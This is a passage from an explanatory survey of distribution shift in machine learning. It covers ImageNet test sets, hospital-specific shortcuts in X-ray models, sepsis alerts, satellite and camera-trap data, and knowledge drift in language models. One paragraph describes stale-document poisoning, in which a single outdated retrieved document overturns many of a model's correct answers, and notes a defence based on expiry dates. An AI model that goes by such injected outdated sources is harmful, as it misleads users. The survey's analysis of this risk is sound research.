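(0.8 × 0.19) / (0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.86

and the same calculation for the Flickr image gives about 0.41. Their expected true frequencies are about 86% and 72%. The two images match on paper, but the Flickr image is probably harder.

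Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. If ImageNet's frequencies follow Beta(α + 1, β), Flickr's follow Beta(α, β), and n workers vote on each image, the frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

n/(n + α + β) · (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · (Flickr's distribution)

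With α = β = 2 and ten votes, 29% of the new set looks like unfiltered Flickr images. Forty votes would reduce this share to 9%, but no finite number of votes would bring it to zero.

They then collected 40 new votes per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new set went from a small advantage to a deficit of 4.5 points. Both averages were higher than in the first study, probably because they screened and paid workers differently. To check that this difference did not create the result, they repeated the matching on the original votes, using five per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

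To see how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images so that their selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

- Using the 40 new votes directly, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still suffers from the same bias, because 40 votes are noisy too.
- The jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result with one vote left out at a time, brought it down to 4.6.
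- A statistical model of the true frequencies, with the voting noise built in, gave 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5 either way.

The remaining 3.6 points may include more bias of the same kind. The correction does not account for some workers clicking more readily than others, and ImageNet's images passed two rounds of human checking several years apart, while the new ones passed only one. Some of the gap could also come from adaptive overfitting or other differences between the sets. After the correction, each extra point on ImageNet goes with 1.01 points (± 0.09) on ImageNet-V2, so better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy, which weakens one argument against overfitting.

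The correction explains most of the drop, but the models are still sensitive to slightly less obvious photographs. People seem to be less sensitive. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people scored about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet. The correction also does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, which did not depend on matching workers' votes.

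### ObjectNet: unusual poses, backgrounds and viewpoints

Photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical ways. A chair usually stands upright in a room, so a model can learn the room along with the chair. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed these regularities by having crowdworkers photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions for which kind of object to use, how to rotate it, where to put it and what viewpoint to photograph it from. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the accuracy of models from AlexNet to the best of 2018 dropped by 40–45%.

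ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model. Every image also has a one-pixel red border, so anyone can search for copies that have leaked into other datasets.

Pose, background and viewpoint may not explain the whole drop. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many scenes are cluttered with several objects, so a model can correctly name one object and be marked wrong because the label refers to another. Barbu and colleagues had described the objects as largely centred and unobstructed. According to Taori and colleagues, Borji also found possible problems with the labels, but a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them. His follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), still recommends ObjectNet as a test of realistic conditions.

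Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a drop in accuracy easier to identify. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) trained models on 200,000 Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new type of camera. They tested the models on pictures from other years, from an older camera and from France. Error rates roughly doubled on the French shopfronts, where the architecture looks different, but changing the year or the camera had much less effect.

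### ImageNet-A: photographs that fool a particular model

Another way to find hard images is to keep only those that a model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. Then they limited how often each kind of mistake could appear, and picked clear, single-object pictures by hand from what remained. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 were left after the first step, 1,452 after the second and 80 after the third.

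ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. The "natural adversarial examples" of the paper's title are adversarial only in how they were selected. The photographs are not perturbed, so there is no budget ε, and they stay the same whichever model a researcher tests.

Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the 200 categories in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would score about 90%, though these students had spent months collecting the images and are not typical viewers. Many of the errors suggest that the networks relied on shortcuts, such as associating snow with shovels and wood with nails. The networks also labelled frames of a swimming alligator inconsistently, with answers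 including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Because ImageNet-A was filtered against ResNet-50, a low score on it reflects both how hard the images are and how similar a model is to ResNet-50. If two models are each right on 90% of ordinary photographs and their errors are independent, the second will score 90% on the images the first gets wrong. If their errors coincide completely, it will score zero. DenseNet-121's result shows that networks of that period shared most of these errors. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while among models with higher accuracy, scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Filtering against a different network would probably have changed the point where scores start to rise and produced a different set of hard images.

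### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: renditions instead of photographs

Workers collecting images for ImageNet were originally instructed to include only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Models trained on ImageNet have therefore had few such images to learn from, and two test sets use these kinds of images.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with results restricted to black and white. They removed irrelevant results by hand and kept 50 images per category, adding flipped or rotated copies where they had too few. AlexNet classified 12% of the images correctly. It mistook an Afghan hound for a mop and a stethoscope for a hook, which suggests that it relied more on local texture and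 curves than on overall shape.

ImageNet-R comes from the same 2020 work as the shopfront pictures. Its 30,000 images show 200 ImageNet categories in forms such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys and sculptures. The team collected them mainly from Flickr with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", had workers filter them, and then checked them by hand. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has ten times as many labelled images, lowered the error only to 62.8%.

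*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) points out that ImageNet-Sketch is, in content, a subset of ImageNet-R, so the two sets are not independent tests. Both measure whether a model recognises objects without their natural colours and textures, but they barely test how it handles unusual poses or cluttered rooms.

### What web-scale models changed

Models trained on much larger collections did far better on all three sets. *DINOv2* (2023) reports scores for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned web images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports scores for a version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images. In both cases, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of the unchanged network, using ImageNet photographs.

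| Test set | Early score | OpenCLIP (scores from 2023) | DINOv2 (scores from 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% (ResNet-50) | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 66.4% | 59.4% |

The table shows how far scores had risen by 2024, and newer models have appeared since. As with corrupted images, the test images may also resemble the training data. ImageNet-R is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of drawings and toys, so a model trained on web images may have seen many similar pictures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had already noted this about Instagram pictures, which helped on ImageNet-R when the larger ImageNet collection had not. Some tests of web-scale models also build the styles into the classifier. They compare each image with descriptions of every category, and the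 descriptions listed in *Perception Encoder* (2025) include "a tattoo of a" and "the origami", each followed by the category's name. A high score on ImageNet-R therefore shows that such a model can handle renditions, but not that it could handle a style that was not in its training data.

### Errors in the labels

ImageNet's labels also limit what a score can show. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 of its validation images, from 625 categories, listing every category that appeared in each image. About 38% of the images showed more than one category, and 4.3% showed none. For another 9.5%, the new labels did not include the original one.

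| Model | Kind of model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest tested) | Matches images with text | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose multimodal model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose multimodal model | 68.7% | 76.7% |

With the new labels, the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of GPT-4o's 6-point gain, possibly as much as 4.3 points, comes from the scoring, which counts any answer as correct when an image shows none of the categories. But EVA-02 still gave the old label on roughly 60% of the images where the old label was not among the new ones, so it had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits along with the objects.

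The new labels contain errors too. When the annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in roughly half of the single-label cases. Label errors can also distort the measured effect of a shift. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were checked by hand in several rounds, so a general-purpose model may lose more accuracy to bad labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs than on the shifted images, which would make its drop look smaller than it is.

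## What has gone wrong in medicine, remote sensing and ecology?

Models that detect disease, classify satellite images or identify animals have often scored well on held-out data from the same sources as their training data, then lost accuracy at a new hospital, in a new country or on a new camera. The usual causes are different equipment, a different mix of cases, and local habits in collecting and labelling data. In some cases the model was only part of the problem, because the study had changed the definition of the disease or the clinic could not supply what the software needed.

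### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana's images for testing. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

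| Trained on | New patients from the training source | The other hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other hospital. The models' smaller drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

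The score of 0.931 is the highest in the table and the most misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of about

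0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. They also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was an especially strong clue, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, they drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Pooling data from several hospitals may still help. The model trained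 on both hospitals' full data did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Training and testing within one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

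Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, and some training sets took all the COVID-19 images from one collection and all the others from another. A model can then learn to recognise the collection rather than the disease. Methods that weaken such an association don't help when it is perfect, because no training image is an exception to it. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington rebuilt such models and tested them on images from other hospital systems. Accuracy fell by half, according to the university's Allen School (2021). Maps of the influential parts of each image highlighted text markers, corners and the diaphragm, as well as, or instead of, the lungs. Models trained on a second collection, which came from a single region and seemed less likely to have this flaw, also did worse on outside images. DeGrave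 thought it unlikely that many hospitals had used such models for diagnosis, since doctors relied mainly on laboratory tests.

Testing a model at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays that show the condition often show a tube as well. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that looks for tubes might do well at many hospitals but miss emergency patients who have not yet been treated. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the same example to illustrate that better scores on familiar data need not mean better scores on new data.

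### Tumour slides and camera traps

Koh and colleagues measured this kind of performance drop on the WILDS datasets by training standard networks in the ordinary way and comparing their in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. Four of the datasets come from medicine, ecology and remote sensing.

| Dataset | Task | What is new in the OOD data | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
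| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Name the use of a building or piece of land | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 |

A model may score lower on new data simply because the data are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where they grow densely, so a model would do worse in dense fields even if it had trained on them. To account for this in the two satellite datasets, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new years or countries, and tested both models on the same new images. For the camera traps, the ID score comes from other days at the training cameras. For the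 tumour slides, it comes from other patches of the training slides, which probably inflates the score.

The tumour slides came from five Dutch hospitals and vary mainly because hospitals stain tissue differently. Models trained on three of the hospitals scored 84.9% at a fourth and 70.3% at the fifth, which Koh and colleagues had chosen because its slides looked the most different. A developer who validated the model only at the fourth hospital would therefore have greatly overestimated its accuracy at the fifth. Accuracy also varied with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs. Half of the patches in every test contained tumour, so prevalence cannot explain the drop. The fifth hospital's slides were not simply harder either, since accuracy on nine of its ten slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9% when Koh and colleagues moved the tenth into the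 training data.

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or movement sets off. Macro F1 balances missed animals against false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. At new cameras it fell by 16 points, while plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. This suggests that rare species account for much of the loss, although macro F1 also depends on which species happen to appear in each test set.

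A fixed camera photographs the same background every time, along with whichever animals live nearby, so a model can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular species. Lighting, camera angle and vegetation also differ between sites. Sara Beery and colleagues reported in 2018 that recognition models did poorly at new sites, which they called "terra incognita". They also found that results usually improve when a separate detector finds the animal first, or when the software combines its predictions over a burst of photographs. Both methods reduce the influence of any one background or bad frame, but the detector needs expensive training data in which people have drawn boxes around the animals.

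### Satellite images

On FMoW, the large gap between regions appeared only when the years changed too. Models trained on images from before 2013 classified 69.1% of African images from that period correctly, a higher accuracy than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, they scored 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 59% in every other region. The training data contained few African images, but a shortage of examples does not fully explain the drop in Africa, because Oceania also had few and accuracy there fell only from 69.9% to 59.1%. Training on images from both periods raised the worst-region score on the later images to 48.6%. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 points of the loss, and some of the rest may come from the later images being harder.

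PovertyMap is meant to estimate wealth in countries that have satellite images but no recent surveys, so the drop affects the countries where the estimates would be most useful. Koh and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for urban and rural areas and reported the lower value. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 means the predictions account for about 20% of the variation in wealth instead of 36%.

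Newer Earth-observation models answer written questions about satellite and aerial images. *RemoteShield* (Min, Yao et al., 2026) tested several by adding simulated cloud and fog to the images and using a language model to rewrite the questions as casual, rambling or abbreviated requests. On scene classification, GeoChat, a model specialised for such images, fell from 65.4% to 39.3%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL fell only from 68.2% to 63.3%. Specialised models were not always more fragile, since on question answering EarthDial, which is also specialised, lost about 13 points, as did Qwen3-VL.

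Min and colleagues then trained their own model, RemoteShield, to prefer answers that hold up when the image and wording change. When both changed together, its question-answering score fell only 2.8 points, from 89.5% to 86.7%, but this does not show how much of the loss came from the simulated clouds. The model might also do less well on other kinds of alteration, because they trained it on the same kinds they used in the test. Simulated cloud is also a milder test than a new region or a new satellite sensor, either of which can change the whole appearance of an image.

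### Sepsis alerts and local practice

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

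Epic's own test and the University of Michigan's used different definitions of sepsis as well as different hospitals. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The fall in AUC therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a new definition of the label and a stricter rule about timing, which the study can't separate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that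 external tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

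| Health system | AUC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, run on the same patients without showing clinicians its alerts, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. Part of the second version's advantage may come from its alerts, which could have prompted clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders. But sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, so this effect was probably small.

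Alert thresholds did not carry over between hospitals, even after local adjustment. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan and Oregon had the lowest AUCs. Both are referral centres where most sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department, and earlier research suggests that such cases are harder to predict. Their lower AUCs may therefore reflect their patients more than any mismatch between the model and the hospital.

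### When the clinic is the problem

Some of the sepsis model's remaining problems lie outside its predictions. Epic advises hospitals to disregard a patient's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that hour with no count available, so staff had no usable score before the illness began. At Emory the share was 9.8%. These figures depend partly on how quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood, which retraining the model would not change. Staff would also have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces the workload but does not make any single alert more accurate.

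Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand shows why researchers need to study the model and the clinic separately. Nurses photograph the back of the eye, and a Google system checks the photographs for signs of the disease, which can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

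*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested a deep learning system in Thailand's national screening programme. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, judged against retina specialists. This is the overall accuracy, which may have differed among the eleven clinics. In the same study, 31.5% of patients were referred because of eye disease, poor eyesight or photographs the system could not grade. This combined figure does not show how many referrals came from ungradable photographs. Better cameras or more practice for the nurses might reduce that number. Accepting lower-quality photographs might also reduce it, but could lead to more wrong answers. Higher accuracy on clear photographs would not help patients whose photographs cannot be graded.

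## What happens when the world changes and the model does not?

A model can lose accuracy when its setting changes over time, even if it stays in the same hospital or uses the same camera. Language models name executives who have left their posts, and risk scores built on one decade's patients misjudge risk for the next decade's patients. Web search corrects most outdated facts, though models still make mistakes when using the results. For risk scores and classifiers, the main defence is to check accuracy regularly and update the model, but the checks are often late because the true outcomes take weeks or months to arrive.

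Temporal drift is distribution shift that comes with the passage of time, so P describes the training period and Q some later date. It takes several forms:

- Stale facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a drifted fact as one whose correct answer now differs from the correct answer at the model's training cutoff.
- New vocabulary, such as "COVID-19", which no text contained before the disease had a name. This is a covariate shift.
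- Changed relations between inputs and outcomes, as when a better treatment means that patients with the same symptoms now survive. This is concept shift, which the literature on drift calls concept drift.

### Does a larger language model age more slowly?

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

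Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on unseen documents from those two years.

| Text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (public collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
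| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened as test documents got further from the training period, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall, but its perplexity rose at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model beat the larger one that was two years old.

That larger model had 448 million parameters, and some models now have more than a thousand times as many. Newer evidence suggests that increasing size raises accuracy but doesn't stop the decline. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), larger models such as GPT-5 chose the current medical recommendation more often than smaller ones, but every model did worse on more recent guidelines. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff.

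New words were especially hard for the older model. Lazaridou and colleagues found a perplexity of 110 on 287 words that had become much more common after training, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. Perplexity was 695 at a word's first appearance in a document but only 76 at its second, if the first was still in the text the model could see. The model could then copy the word without having learned it in training. Supplying the relevant text also helped with facts. When given the 2009 news articles that contained the answers, a model trained up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained up to the end of 2009.

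### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguished this from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave a model the lowest perplexity. RedPajama, an open model, fitted versions from 2019 best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

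They found two causes. Web crawls contain many old pages, so more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data dated from before 2023. The software that removes duplicates also missed copies that differed only slightly, for example in spacing, so old versions could appear many times and the current one only once. Effective cutoffs therefore differ by source, and a model can be up to date on one subject and years behind on another. Developers can partly control this. Those who built the Pile, an older training collection, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile fitted Wikipedia's text from that month best.

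Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much either. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical test to find when scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
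| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model may reflect separate stages of training. But models from nine companies have a drop in the second half of February 2023, which is unlikely if the companies trained on separate schedules. A change in the questions around that date, or in web data that the companies share, seems a better explanation. The test also can't fully separate missing knowledge from caution, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions after its last drop.

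A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), that date may cover only the main training data, and user feedback collected later can leak information about subsequent events. Some developers now give more detail. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists separate cutoffs for "reliable knowledge" and training data. Both are January 2026, and the model came out on 9 June, so its knowledge was already more than four months old at release.

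### What search, editing and further training repair

Web search corrects most outdated answers. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions about them correctly without search and 93.5% with it, excluding questions it did not answer.

The remaining errors often came from not reading the sources. In just over half of its searches, Luna saw only the search engine's short extracts. In one case it confirmed that a man was PayPal's chief executive five months after the company had replaced him. Across seven model configurations that received identical search results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Some of this difference may arise because weaker models opened fewer pages. In a more direct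 test, with the right page in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B accepted none of 50 outdated sports claims, down from 14 when it had to find the page itself. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

Search helps less when sources conflict. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 difficult questions about changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, and the leading systems had already found the right evidence in most of their remaining failures. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct documents and 64.6% when outdated ones were mixed in. Its score fell to 34.0% when the mix also included off-topic, re-dated and fabricated pages and the web addresses were hidden. Many of the questions had been revised until leading models failed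 them, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors.

A search tool can also make a correct model wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models superseded guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to trust it. Telling the models the dates of the document and the question made little difference. When the prompt also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 test cases and the largest Llama model in 47. Organisations that connect a model to their own archive would therefore benefit from recording when each document expires.

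Knowledge editing changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers had tested it mainly on small or artificial sets of edits, so Thede, Roth and colleagues built a test from more than 500,000 questions about real changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts (*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, 2025). Editing corrects only the facts that someone has identified as changed.

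Further training on recent text exposes a model to everything in that text, but the model can forget older material. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model on 114 monthly web crawls, one after another. When each update included a fixed share of older data, the model nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Including older data was essential for performance on general web text, but it could make the model worse on fast-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch.

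Neither search nor retraining makes future events predictable. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) asked models to predict events in each day's news. Between 2020 and 2024, accuracy fell by an average of 21.6% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles raised their accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time.

### Classifiers and risk scores

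In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect for models that classify images, headlines and patients. They trained each model on data from earlier years and compared its scores on held-out data from those years with its scores on data from later years.

| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Tell boys from girls in American yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
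| Name the land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Predict readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Predict death in hospital (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Assign a news headline to a section | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Assign a research paper to a field by its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

They also tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training, and none was consistently better. Training on the data in time order, which favours recent examples, raised accuracy on research papers to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images to 44.3%. Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as a model ages. The yearbook models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

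Commercial models have also become less accurate over time. Yao and colleagues cite one that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the true number.

Some models keep ranking people correctly while their probabilities become wrong, which is a loss of calibration. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgical risk score gives a group of patients a 10% chance of dying, but safer surgery has cut their death rate to 5%. Their odds of dying have fallen from 1/9 to 1/19, a factor of 9/19. If the odds fell by the same factor for everyone, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 9/19 corrects the score, and a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 17%. This correction, called recalibration, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. It requires estimating only one number and needs far fewer new cases than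 retraining.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

COVID-19 changed hospitals abruptly and at a known time, so researchers could separate sudden drift from slow drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US Veterans Health Administration, did this by measuring change from 2016 to 2018 and from 2019 to 2020 separately.

Some of the changes that Covid-19 caused in hospital data were temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery. During the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations and its patients were sicker. Both had almost returned to normal after the second wave, so a model retrained on the first wave alone would have learned from a mix of patients that soon disappeared. However, anaesthetists continued to record patients'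 general health more thoroughly than before.

Different measures of performance can also move in opposite directions. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth and colleagues studied a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. After the pandemic began, its AUC fell while the area under its precision–recall curve rose. This area averages the positive predictive value over many thresholds, so it too tends to rise when the outcome becomes more common.

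Some models keep performing well when conditions change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed one hospital's tool for predicting which blood cultures would find bacteria from October 2021 to September 2022. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, and treatment rules changed monthly. The tool's AUC was 0.78, within the range of the original tests. It is unclear how common such stability is because, according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, researchers have evaluated most clinical models only on past records.

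### What to monitor

A monitoring system logs the time, model version, inputs and score for each prediction, along with what staff did in response. It adds the true outcome once it is known. Software then compares recent records with those from a reference period.

Tests on the inputs need no outcomes, so they can run immediately. A common one is the population stability index, which divides a variable into ranges and adds up (q − p) · ln(q/p), where p and q are the old and new shares of records in each range. If emergency operations rise from 30% to 45% of all operations, the index is

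0.15 × ln(0.45/0.30) + (−0.15) × ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ 0.10

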